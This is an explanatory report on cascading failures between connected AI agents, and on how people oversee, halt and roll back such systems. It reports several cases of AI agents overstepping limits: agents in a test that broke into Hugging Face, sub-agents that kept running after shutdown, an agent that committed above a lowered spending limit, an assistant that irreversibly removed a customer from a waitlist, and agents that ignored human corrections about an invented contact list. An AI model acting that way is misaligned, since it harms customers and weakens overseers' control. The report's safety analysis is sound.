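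A wave of outages in November 2026 also raised suspicions about AI. Microsoft 365 was disrupted for about 24 hours on 12 and 13 November, and Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports Microsoft's statement that the cause was technical and not an AI agent. A faulty router in Arkansas led to more than 18,000 flight cancellations. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports that experts blame old infrastructure combined with a rush to patch software, because AI models now find flaws faster than companies can safely fix them. If they are right, AI contributed by creating more repair work, which is a different problem from agents misreading each other.

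### What the surveys count

Surveys suggest that incidents involving AI agents are common, but the incidents they count include much more than cascades. The most prominent figure comes from *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, for which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 65 per cent reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. An incident could be a leaked file, a misused password or an agent deleting something, and the published results do not show how many involved errors that spread from one agent to another.

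Token Security, which sells security products for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The Alliance's analysts handled the data. According to the release, 43 per cent reported operational disruption and 35 per cent reported financial losses, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those who had an incident. In the second case, about 28 per cent of all respondents had an incident that disrupted operations, and an unknown fraction of those incidents would be cascades.

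The figure is harder to interpret because no respondent reported an incident without a material effect on the business. Minor incidents are normally more common than serious ones, so respondents may have forgotten small errors or not considered them incidents. The figure would then exclude many misreadings that someone caught early, along with any that nobody noticed.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published another survey in the same month, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents*, which put the figure at 47 per cent. This one asked about security incidents and was commissioned by Zenity, another security company. The 18-point gap could come from differences in the wording, the respondents or both. Neither percentage measures how often agents fail, because a company with thousands of agents and one incident counts the same as a company whose only agent fails every week.

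### How companies deploy agents

Cascades between AI agents can happen only when agents act on each other's output, and until recently few companies seem to have had many agents that did. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems that companies were using or piloting. Of the 67 systems for which they had an answer, only about five (8 per cent) mainly served other software. People used the rest, and could question a strange result before anything else acted on it.

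Most of these agents also had little freedom to act on their own. In 68 per cent of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 per cent it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team let its agent write bug reports for engineers but not change the live system.

A failure that involves few steps can still do a lot of harm, as the invented example of the tenfold forecasting error illustrates. The number of steps matters less than whether the person checks before or after an agent places an order.

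The data are from April to November 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Newer data from one AI developer shows a similar mix of supervision and growing independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that its customers' agents took through software tools. A person appeared to have some involvement in 73 per cent of them, and only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for complex ones, where a mistake may be harder to spot.

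Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping. The longest one in a thousand stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so many had moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

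These figures mainly describe programmers. Software engineering made up nearly half the actions in Anthropic's sample, while finance, sales and e-commerce each accounted for a few per cent at most. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see every check its customers had in place.

The Alliance's January survey covers a wider range of companies but relies on their own accounts. In it, 13 per cent described their agents as fully autonomous, while 53 per cent let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier ones. A stock reorder or a delivery booking could easily count as low-risk, but an order of this kind carried the oat milk error to the manufacturer.

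### How common are cascades?

No source gives a rate for cascades caused by AI agents misreading each other's messages. They were probably uncommon in 2025, because few agents sent their output directly to other software and people were often involved between steps. This doesn't show that connecting agents is safe, because if only a few companies have connected them, there will be few reported cascades even if the connections fail often.

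The number of connections may also be rising. In November 2026, Microsoft began offering some customers Copilot Autopilot, an agent with its own identity and memory that can follow up on recurring work, though it can ask a person to review important actions. The low exposure that Pan and colleagues found a year earlier may not last.

Public records are also more likely to include failures that people can see. When AWS stopped working, customers noticed within minutes and expected an explanation. A cascade that produces plausible prices or slightly excessive orders doesn't interrupt anything. Noe Ramos, an executive at the software company Agiloft, calls this silent failure at scale, and warns in the Știrile ProTV report that small errors can build up without the organisation noticing.

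Feedback often arrives too late to help. Pan and colleagues found that most of the agents they studied had no fast, automatic signal that an answer was wrong. Programmers can run tests on an agent's code, but a team using agents for insurance approvals learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. By then, someone has to trace the loss to a message that an agent misread weeks earlier.

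Even an AI provider with access to millions of actions may not see how they are connected. Anthropic could analyse its business customers' agents only one action at a time and could not reconstruct the sequences. In the oat milk example, it might have recorded an order, a confirmation, a pallet request and a payment as four ordinary actions. Companies can also lack a full view of their own agents. In the Alliance's survey, 82 per cent of respondents had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about.

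Complete records would help show what has gone wrong, but few companies publish them. One small business did in *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026), a study of failures in its own team of people and AI agents, based on about 4,000 recorded conversations over five months. The business cautions that its counts apply only to its own system. Most companies have less reason to look for such failures and little reason to publish what they find. If agents misread each other and left a wholesaler with an unwanted pallet of oat milk, the wholesaler would probably record it as a bad forecast.

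## How much time do people have to intervene?

To stop a cascade, someone has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a remedy, decide to act, and act. The agents keep making errors during all four stages, so the damage depends on how long the stages take in total and whether the errors arrive steadily or multiply. The best evidence comes from share trading and aviation, where the automated systems did not use language models.

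### From noticing to acting

In many activities, the fastest anyone can notice a cue and physically react is about one second, according to *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012). The paper cites research in which a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

These figures are for an alert person who recognises the danger immediately. There is no comparable standard time for understanding a fault and deciding what to do, which can take far longer when the fault is unfamiliar. Knight's senior staff noticed the trouble at the opening, so the firm spent nearly all of the 45 minutes looking for the cause and trying fixes. Its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, which the SEC said they needed. In the AWS outage, DynamoDB's addresses were repaired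 two hours and 37 minutes after they were lost.

A company can sometimes act before it understands a failure. Knight's staff could have disconnected the router without knowing about the reused flag, and a rule written in advance could have settled whether to do so. Such a rule will sometimes stop a healthy system, and it helps only when stopping is a remedy. AWS's engineers had to understand the fault in their system because switching something off would not have restored the missing addresses.

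### Steady and multiplying errors

Knight's router produced wrong trades at a roughly steady rate, averaging about 1,480 a second, though the rate probably rose after the rollback. At a steady rate, each minute of delay adds about as much damage as the last. At the average rate, stopping the router a minute sooner would have avoided about 2 per cent of the trades.

Nobody could have enforced the $2 million limit on Knight's holding account by watching a screen. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it held and those it owed. If they grew evenly, they grew by nearly $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than one second.

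Errors grow exponentially when each one causes more than one other on average. If each wrong message causes an average of 1.5 more, and each round of messages takes 10 seconds, a single wrong message leads to 1.5ⁿ wrong messages in round n. After five minutes, or 30 rounds, the latest round contains about 190,000 wrong messages, and all the rounds together contain about 575,000.

Growth like this can't last long, because agents can handle only so many messages at once. If the same agents can handle at most 100 wrong messages per round between them, they reach that limit after two minutes, and the error then spreads at a steady rate instead of multiplying. By five minutes they have acted on about 2,160 wrong messages, and another 930 are waiting. Genuine orders may be stuck in the same queue. The spread that Xie and colleagues measured among five agents slowed for a similar reason, since there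 were soon no new agents for the error to reach.

The table adds a gain of 0.8, at which the error dies out by itself, and shows the total number of wrong messages the agents have acted on in each case.

| Time since the first error | Gain of 1.5 | Gain of 1.5, at most 100 per round | Gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 32 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 minutes | 390 | 360 | 5 |
| 3 minutes | 4,400 | 960 | 5 |
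| 5 minutes | 575,000 | 2,160 | 5 |

When wrong messages multiply without limit, even a short delay greatly increases the damage. Suppose staff take 30 seconds to notice the problem, two minutes to find the cause, one minute to decide what to do and 30 seconds to act. By then, the agents have acted on about 50,500 wrong messages. If staff stop the system before looking for the cause, they stop it after two minutes, when the agents have acted on about 390. If wrong messages arrived at a steady rate, postponing the diagnosis would only halve the number.

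### Market events too fast for people

Some events end before anyone can react. Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds. They counted only those in which the price moved at least ten times in one direction without reversing and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. They found 18,520, or a dozen or more per trading day across all the shares. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds each, a fortieth of the time a person needs to notice and react.

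The pattern of these price crashes and spikes changed at about the speed of human reactions. The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, meaning that size and frequency were related in a regular way. That relationship broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They interpret this as the point where people stop taking part and machines alone set prices. The journal version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), describes a new regime in which humans "lose the ability to intervene in real time".

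Johnson and colleagues attribute the change to crowding, in which many agents use the same strategy. In their model, each agent tracks the last m price movements, and there are 2^(m+1) possible strategies for responding to them. Very fast programs have to be simple, so they track few past movements and have few strategies available. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies for 100 agents, or about six agents per strategy, so many agents buy or sell at the same moment. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and agents seldom share one. Typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of agents in a crowded market, but only in proportion to the square root of that number when agents use different strategies.

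Later evidence suggests a different cause for many of these events. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used nearly the same definition to study 100 heavily traded US shares in each of 2014 and 2021. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though a third of the 2021 events fell on a single day of unusual buying pressure. The largest price jumps tended to occur after little trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before events began. Both patterns suggest that the market was short of orders. In such a market, one large order from a person or a program can move the price sharply.

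Neither study identifies who placed the orders, so the cause is unresolved. Henrichs and colleagues do agree that events this short severely limit what people can do. They also found that most prices stayed near their extreme for at least the first few trades afterwards, so someone can lose money even when an event ends in under a second.

### The pace of AI agents

AI agents work much more slowly than trading programs. Each step takes seconds or minutes, because a language model has to generate text and often wait for other software. Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, and Verma reported that a whole task took 10 to 15 minutes.

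Slower agents give people more time. If each round in the earlier example took 45 seconds instead of 10, the error would take 22.5 minutes to grow as much as it did in five. With ten-minute rounds, it would take five hours. Even then, an error that starts at midnight could grow that much before anyone arrives at work.

Many slow agents can also outpace a reviewer if they work in parallel. Suppose that 200 agents each take one action a minute and a reviewer needs 20 seconds to check an action. The reviewer checks three actions a minute, while the agents take 200. At the end of an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has checked 1,440 of 96,000 actions, or 1.5 per cent. The company would need 67 reviewers to check them all. In general, the number of reviewers needed is:

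number of agents × time per check ÷ time between one agent's actions

### Why watching is not enough

A company could hire 67 reviewers and still miss a misreading, because each message may look valid. The wholesaler's order for twelve cases of oat milk looked like any other, and a reviewer would have needed more than 20 seconds to look up the café chain's earlier orders.

Alarms can draw attention to unusual messages, but false alarms take up attention too. Suppose one message in 1,000 is wrong, and an alarm catches every wrong message but also goes off for 1 per cent of the correct ones. Staff then receive about ten false alarms for every real error. They may start to ignore alarms, or they may never treat the warnings as alarms, as happened with Knight's 97 e-mails.

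Checking everything by hand has the opposite problem, because errors are so rare. At the same error rate and 20 seconds per check, a reviewer works for about five and a half hours to find one mistake. Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, argues that people are fundamentally bad at this kind of job, according to an article reposted in JDA Solutions' *PSU Aeronautical Professor points the ODYSSEY to an AI system*. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for “Team Autonomy” to Safeguard Global Airspace*, she suggests that automation do the dull system checks instead, while pilots fly enough to stay skilled and engaged.

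Pilots have long had to supervise several automated systems that affect each other. Rayo and colleagues (2025) re-examined eighteen aviation incidents and accidents to see how automation had helped or hindered the crews. The safety researcher David Woods lists their findings in a slide presentation, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025).

Several findings describe what can keep people from noticing or understanding a fault. Too many alerts could hide the one that mattered, and the cues could be too ambiguous to identify the fault. One automated system could also hide a problem in another by compensating for it, until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. In a business, the equivalent would be a purchasing agent that buys from a second supplier, without reporting it, whenever the first supplier's agent misreads an order. Because the shelves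 stay full, nobody investigates until the second supplier runs out.

Other findings were that crews could be unsure which system had authority over a function, and that the automation could change its settings without making this clear to them. The automation sometimes handed control back to the crew late and abruptly. Faults could also speed up events, or occur during a busy phase of flight when the crew had less time than they expected to diagnose them. An automated safeguard could give a false alert and prompt the wrong response.

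The study covers only flights in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often crews fail to control automation. It also found that crews play a central part in resolving such faults by changing which automated systems are active. That is a reason to keep people involved, provided they can clearly see what the systems are doing. Woods proposes displays that show what each agent will do next, but says that so far only custom examples exist, without tools that work at scale.

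### Approval, supervision or a ban

The most cautious policy is to require a person's approval for every action, so that a cascade can't move faster than the reviewers. But with 200 agents and one reviewer, most of the work would sit in a queue, and a reviewer under pressure to clear it might approve anything that looked normal. The delay could also cause misreadings, because information can go out of date while a request waits.

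A company can reduce the load by requiring approval only for actions that it can't undo. In Anthropic's sample, about 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, 200 agents taking one action a minute would produce fewer than two requests a minute, which one reviewer could handle. But this can miss a cascade made up of actions that each look reversible. The wholesaler could have cancelled the order for 288 cartons, the extra pallet or the larger van, but only if someone had noticed in time.

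Under supervision by exception, agents act without prior approval and a person steps in when something looks wrong. This lets people concentrate on the few cases that need judgement. The aviation findings suggest that it is risky to rely on this method alone, because the supervisor may receive an ambiguous alert late and know little about what has happened so far.

Supporters of this approach can reply that a supervisor can watch totals instead of following every message. At Knight, the totals of orders entering and leaving the router would have been enough. This makes supervision possible at a much larger scale, as long as somebody has worked out in advance what totals are normal. But Knight's system traded so fast that an automatic halt would have had to act on the totals before a person could.

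Tom Davenport, who co-authored a book on AI agents, doubts that people can oversee large groups of agents at all. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), he argues that a person can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten" agents and that governments should outlaw large swarms. His main example is a test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A person who spent ten seconds on each message or file would have needed more than 194 hours to review them all.

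Davenport also rejects the main technical alternative, which is to have agents monitor each other. He cites a Google DeepMind paper that relies on this idea, though the researchers admit that nobody has yet worked out how to do it. The tests of correlated errors also suggest that monitoring agents could share the blind spots of the agents they watch.

He is right that nobody can read everything a large swarm does. The limit of ten is less convincing, because he offers no measurement for it and the workload depends on speed as well as numbers. Ten agents that each act once a minute leave a reviewer six seconds per action, while ten that each act every ten minutes leave a full minute. A ban on large swarms would also miss many of the cascades that matter to businesses. The oat milk error involved only a handful of agents, and the AWS outage began with two copies of one program. Two companies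 could each stay within the limit and still connect their agents into a larger network that neither oversees.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). The safeguards must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it operates. The provider can build them into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

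As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The article also requires that they can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness alone won't help a reviewer who has 20 seconds to judge an order that looks valid.

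Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Its strictest check, confirmation by at least two competent people, applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. That check has exceptions for areas including law enforcement and border control.

These duties have not yet taken effect because a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply to high-risk systems embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

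An agent that screens job applicants could therefore fall under Article 14, while one that orders oat milk probably would not. Even for high-risk systems, the article sets no maximum time for a person to respond. If an error multiplies every ten seconds, staff who take four minutes to reach a stop button would be too late. A regulator could still argue that oversight this slow is not "effective" for a system with so much autonomy.

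## What can stop a cascade automatically while it is running?

An automatic safeguard can act before anyone understands a failure, but only on something that software can measure, such as the value of an order or the number of failed requests. A receiver's understanding of a message is much harder to measure, so a safeguard catches a misreading only if the mistake changes the figure it monitors. Most of the evidence comes from share trading and cloud services that ran on conventional software, and some comes from laboratory tests of AI agents.

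### Limits on value and rate

A value limit caps how much an agent can spend or commit, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given time. Under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, US brokers must use limits like these if they trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. The SEC brought its case against Knight under this rule.

Before an order reaches the market, the broker's system must reject it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The system must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that fall outside set price or size limits, either individually or over a short period. It must block unauthorised users and orders that would break trading rules. The broker chooses the limits but, with narrow exceptions, must control the checks itself, so it can't rely on a customer's software to apply them.

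A control that enforced Knight's $2 million limit would have stopped its router about a second after the market opened, as long as the account's figures were updated quickly enough.

A limit doesn't catch errors of ordinary size. An order for 288 cartons of oat milk would look normal from a large customer. Limits on individual agents also fail if one agent can start others, since ten agents with $5,000 each can spend $50,000. Reid and colleagues suggest a ceiling for the whole platform on the number of sub-agents and the resources they use. But in one of their examples of a shared limit, a team of agents uses up its daily allowance of requests to an outside service early, and then even the agents that made few requests can't finish their work.

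### A daily cap and a ten-minute hold

Suppose a café chain's ordering agent normally buys $2,000 of supplies a day. The company caps the agent's orders at $5,000 a day and holds each order for ten minutes before sending it to the supplier. During the hold, a person or another program can cancel the order.

The agent misreads a stock report and orders 2,400 cartons of oat milk at $3 each. The order comes to $7,200, so the cap blocks it immediately. An order for 900 cartons, at $2,700, could have passed the cap, and someone at the company would then have had ten minutes to notice it.

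On another day, a fault makes the agent order 20 unnecessary cartons, worth $60, every 12 minutes. Over eight hours, these 40 orders total $2,400. The day's genuine purchases bring spending to $4,400, which is still under the cap. The hold doesn't help either, because nobody has a reason to cancel an ordinary $60 order. After five days, the company has spent $12,000 on oat milk it doesn't need, well above the cost of the large error. The cap limits the loss to $3,000 a day, the difference between the cap and normal spending, but that loss can recur until someone notices.

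The company could catch the small errors by comparing the agent's orders with the supplies its cafés have used, which it can estimate from sales. Suppose a program halts the agent when orders exceed estimated use by more than $500. Genuine orders only replace what the cafés have used, so only the false orders widen the gap, by $60 each. The ninth false order, 96 minutes after the first, brings the gap to $540 and triggers the halt. By then, the first eight have gone to the supplier, and the company can cancel only the ninth.

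If the same fault had produced a false order every minute, the program would have halted the agent after eight minutes, while all nine orders were still on hold and the company could cancel them. A hold therefore works best against fast errors, because it must last longer than it takes to detect them. A longer hold would catch more of the slow errors, but it would also delay every genuine order.

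A company can limit the delays by holding only actions that it can't reverse, but these are not always obvious. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. A hold that applied only to payments would not have stopped the removal.

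### Comparing outputs with inputs

A program can also compare what enters a system with what leaves it and halt the sender when the totals diverge, a check that Knight's router needed.

The comparison works only if the two figures can differ. The café chain's buying agent compared one "12" with another. It needed a figure that did not depend on the ambiguous message, such as the number of cartons on the delivery note or the chain's usual weekly purchases. A comparison also misses errors that enter before the first count. If a customer's own agent asks for ten times too much and a router passes on exactly that amount, the totals still match.

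### Circuit breakers, isolation and retry limits

A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that halts or slows activity when a measured limit is crossed. Stock exchanges set the limit on price movements. In cloud software, a breaker usually sits between a program and a service it depends on, and counts failed requests. If too many fail, it blocks further requests for a while, then lets a few through as a test and restores the connection if they succeed.

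A breaker that counts failures would have missed the oat milk error, because every request succeeded. Companies that connect AI agents need a breaker tied to a business measure, such as the ratio of reorders to sales. Reid and colleagues suggest responding in stages, from slowing the agents to pausing the whole system, and acknowledge that the thresholds are hard to choose. A low threshold interrupts genuine busy periods, while a high one allows more damage before the system responds.

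Isolation restricts in advance which systems an agent can reach. It doesn't have to detect an error, so it can contain failures nobody has foreseen. At PocketOS, better isolation would have kept the backups out of the coding agent's reach. But isolation can't block an error that travels along a connection the business needs. The wholesaler's stock agent needed to place orders with the manufacturer, and it passed on the false demand in a normal order.

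Retry limits curb the growth caused by repeated requests. A program often resends a failed request, which adds work for a service that may already be overloaded. For example, a café's agent might contact a wholesaler's agent, which contacts a manufacturer's agent, which checks a stock database. If the database is overloaded and each of the three agents tries up to four times, one order can cause up to 64 requests to the database (4 × 4 × 4). If only the manufacturer's agent retries, the order causes at most four.

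Google's published guidance for its reliability engineers warns about this multiplication. It recommends limiting the number of retries and spacing them at increasing, partly random intervals, so that programs don't all retry at once. An overloaded service should reject excess requests early, or give a simpler answer that takes less work, instead of accepting everything and failing. If it has already collapsed, engineers may need to cut off most of its traffic, let it recover, and restore the traffic gradually. This advice comes from running conventional cloud services.

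A retry limit caps the number of attempts, but even one retry can do harm. If a supplier accepts an order but its confirmation gets lost, the buyer's agent may order again and receive two deliveries. Giving each order a unique number, and reusing it for retries, lets the supplier recognise the repeat. This may not help if an AI agent writes a fresh request with a new number, or gives up and orders from another supplier.

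### When halts do harm

After the crash of 6 May 2010, regulators introduced rules that pause trading in an individual share when its price moves too far too quickly. These pauses were severely tested on 24 August 2015.

That morning, amid heavy selling, US exchanges paused trading in hundreds of shares and exchange-traded funds, many of them more than once. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and traders normally keep its price close to the basket's value by buying one and selling the other. With so many pauses, they couldn't reliably value the baskets or complete both trades, and some funds fell far below the value of their shares. The pauses cut off information and trades that other parts of the market needed, though late openings in many shares also contributed to the problem.

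China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market at the start of January 2016. A sharp fall in prices would pause trading briefly, and a slightly larger one would close the market for the rest of the day. Prices crossed both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later, after which regulators suspended the scheme.

One likely reason is that investors who expected the market to close hurried to sell while they still could, which pushed prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. It is hard to measure because prices near a threshold are usually already moving fast for some other reason. In January 2016, investors were also seriously worried about China's economy and currency, so the episode doesn't show how far prices would have fallen without a breaker.

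Automated agents could produce a similar rush. If a spare-parts marketplace stops all orders once stocks fall below 1,000 units, buying agents that know this have a reason to order early as stocks approach that level. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such thresholds secret from the agents that share a resource. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish theirs. Secrecy would make a threshold harder to exploit, though agents could still infer its approximate level after enough halts.

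A safeguard can also remove too much capacity at once. After its October 2025 outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### Why a short pause can help

The strongest evidence for halts is the five-second pause in E-Mini trading in 2010, which gave buyers time to return. China's circuit breaker, by contrast, closed the entire market and gave investors a reason to sell before it triggered.

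The comparison suggests that a pause helps when something useful happens during it, such as new orders arriving or someone checking a stock count. A pause that only postpones the same actions leaves the error in place. If an ordering agent still calculates that a café needs 288 cartons when it restarts, it will order them then.

A short pause does less harm in most businesses than in a stock market. A café seldom suffers if its oat milk order goes out ten minutes late, whereas an investor who can't sell for ten minutes may lose a great deal of money. A company can therefore accept quite a few false alarms to stop one serious cascade. The exceptions include agents that control a cold store or dispatch ambulances, where a pause could do more harm than the error.

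### How others misread a stopped agent

When an agent stops, it no longer replies, and other agents may treat its silence as a signal. Suppose a wholesaler's order agent approves any order unless the credit agent objects within five minutes. If the credit agent halts because of a fault, every order goes through without a credit check.

Another agent may take the silence as a failure. A café's buying agent that hears nothing from its usual supplier may order from a second one, and the café receives both deliveries if the first supplier's agent restarts and fills the original order. Or the buying agent may keep asking, and the supplier's agent then faces hundreds of repeated requests when it comes back.

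Stopping one agent may also fail to stop the work it has handed out. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running after someone shuts down the supervisor that started them. They recommend automatically sending the shutdown signal to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal doesn't arrive.

An agent already at work can miss new instructions. In another of their examples, a company authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it commits to a deal above the new limit. If it had checked again just before agreeing, it would have found the correction.

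Telling AI agents about an error may not be enough to stop a cascade. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

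In the experiment, which involved only a handful of agents and no money, the correction reached the agents as another message to interpret. A dependable stop has to work outside the agent's own reasoning. For example, the company can block the agent's payment credentials or disconnect it from the ordering system, which works whether or not the agent accepts that something is wrong.

### A safe stopped state

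A safely stopped agent takes no new actions, but a small, simple program keeps answering messages for it. When another agent asks about an order, the program might reply that the agent has stopped, that it has not placed order 41, and that the other agent should not retry before 2 p.m. The other agent needs a rule that "stopped" means neither approval nor refusal. Companies can put this status in a shared schema, as long as they also agree on what an agent should do when it receives it.

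The company can keep its halt thresholds secret and still announce when a halt begins. Other agents then don't have to guess what the silence means, and they can't aim for a threshold in advance.

An automatic stop also needs a rule for actions in progress. In the café chain's ordering system, stopping the agent must also freeze the ten-minute timers, or the false orders on hold will go out to the supplier even though the agent has stopped. The system also has to record which orders it has sent, which it has held and which have an unknown status, so that a restart doesn't duplicate any orders.

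Some systems need to keep doing part of their work during a cascade. A payments agent can usually stop sending money, but the agent that controls a cold store should hold the last safe temperature. No single action is safe for every agent, so a company has to decide in advance what each one should do.

An agent's information may be wrong by the time it restarts, so it should first recheck the current stock and its own authority. It should then begin with a few orders, much as Google's guidance advises for restoring traffic after an overload.

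### Current guidance on connected agents

Aikido, a security company, summarises OWASP's measures against cascading failures as isolation boundaries, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing multi-step plans before deployment. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* places the circuit breaker between the agent that plans a task and the one that carries it out, where it can stop a bad plan before the second agent acts on it. PointGuard AI sells such breakers, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. Sotiropoulos also recommends regular exercises in which testers try to start a cascade.

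Singapore's framework gives people a larger role. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (22 January 2026), the digital ministry, MDDI, asks companies to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to choose the points at which a person must approve its actions. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

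In May, IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published a revised version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The revision adds risks that arise when several agents interact, and advice on managing small changes that could have outsized effects in a complex system. Knight's reused flag was a change of that kind. According to the framework, people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. At one of its levels of supervision, an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. A payment threshold by itself would miss the café chain's $60 orders for the same reason the daily cap did.

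The report that Reid and colleagues wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026 gives the most detail on connected agents. A company that owns all the agents can cap them, shut them down and return them to an earlier state. When agents belong to different companies, Reid and colleagues suggest that both sides confirm the terms in a structured message before they commit, then allow a clearance period in which either company can intervene. They also propose compulsory delays and market-style circuit breakers, which need a shared platform. A café chain and a wholesaler that deal directly have no such platform, so each can limit only its own agent unless they agree on more.

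### Tested and borrowed safeguards

Reid and colleagues present their measures as controls that "could in principle" address each failure and leave companies to choose among them. The evidence for the main safeguards varies widely:

| Safeguard | Main support | Does it come from AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | Budgets cut total costs by 3 to 41 per cent in the beer game (Long and colleagues) | Yes, in a simulation |
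| Checks that block messages | Kept planted falsehoods out of the final product in 89 to 94 per cent of runs (Xie and colleagues) | Yes, in a laboratory |
| Circuit breakers on a whole market | The 2010 pause seems to have helped, while China dropped its breaker in 2016 | No, from people and conventional trading programs |
| Retry limits and rejecting excess work | Engineers' experience at Google and AWS | No, from cloud software |
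| Isolation | Long-standing security practice | Mostly from older software |
| Holds and clearance periods | Similar to cooling-off periods in commerce | No, borrowed from dealings between people |

Even the two tests on AI agents cover only part of the problem. Long and colleagues did not design their test to measure whether budgets stop a cascade of misread messages. The checking layer that Xie and colleagues built needs a reliable source to check against, and an ambiguous order often has none.

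Companies have had few chances to gather better evidence. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian firms and others in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. They advise companies that do so to test the whole system in a controlled setting. The test would disable an agent, delay a reply or corrupt a message, and measure whether the other agents contain the fault or amplify it. The café chain could halt its ordering agent halfway through a test purchase and see whether the supplier's agent waits, asks again or ships the oat milk.

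## How far can the damage be undone afterwards?

Stopping a cascade does not undo the wrong orders, payments and deliveries it has already caused. A rollback restores the state from before the mistake. When an action can't be erased, a *compensating action*, such as refunding a payment, is meant to offset it. Database engineers worked out the limits of both methods long before AI agents existed. Researchers have recently begun to test these methods on AI agents, but only in laboratories.

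### Where erasing stops

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has a full record of that state, whoever is making the repair can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The oat milk order fails these conditions one step at a time. The times here are invented:

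| Time | Event | What the wholesaler can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The order agent books 288 cartons instead of 12 | Correct the booking |
| 9:01 | The stock agent drafts an order for another pallet | Correct the booking and delete the draft |
| 9:02 | The pallet order reaches the manufacturer | Correct its own records, but not withdraw the order |
| 9:30 | The café chain pays for 288 cartons | Send a refund, which is a second payment |
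| 11:00 | The van leaves | Call the van back, with the fuel and time already spent |

The wholesaler can erase the error only until 9:02. Before then, the only outsider to have received anything is the café chain, and its confirmation shows "12", which would still match a corrected booking. If the wholesaler restored its database perfectly after 9:02, the pallet would still arrive, and no record would be left to explain it. Whether the manufacturer must accept a cancellation is then a legal question.

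### When other work has used the wrong data

Databases group related changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. When a transaction *commits*, its changes become permanent. If it fails before then, the database *aborts* (cancels) it.

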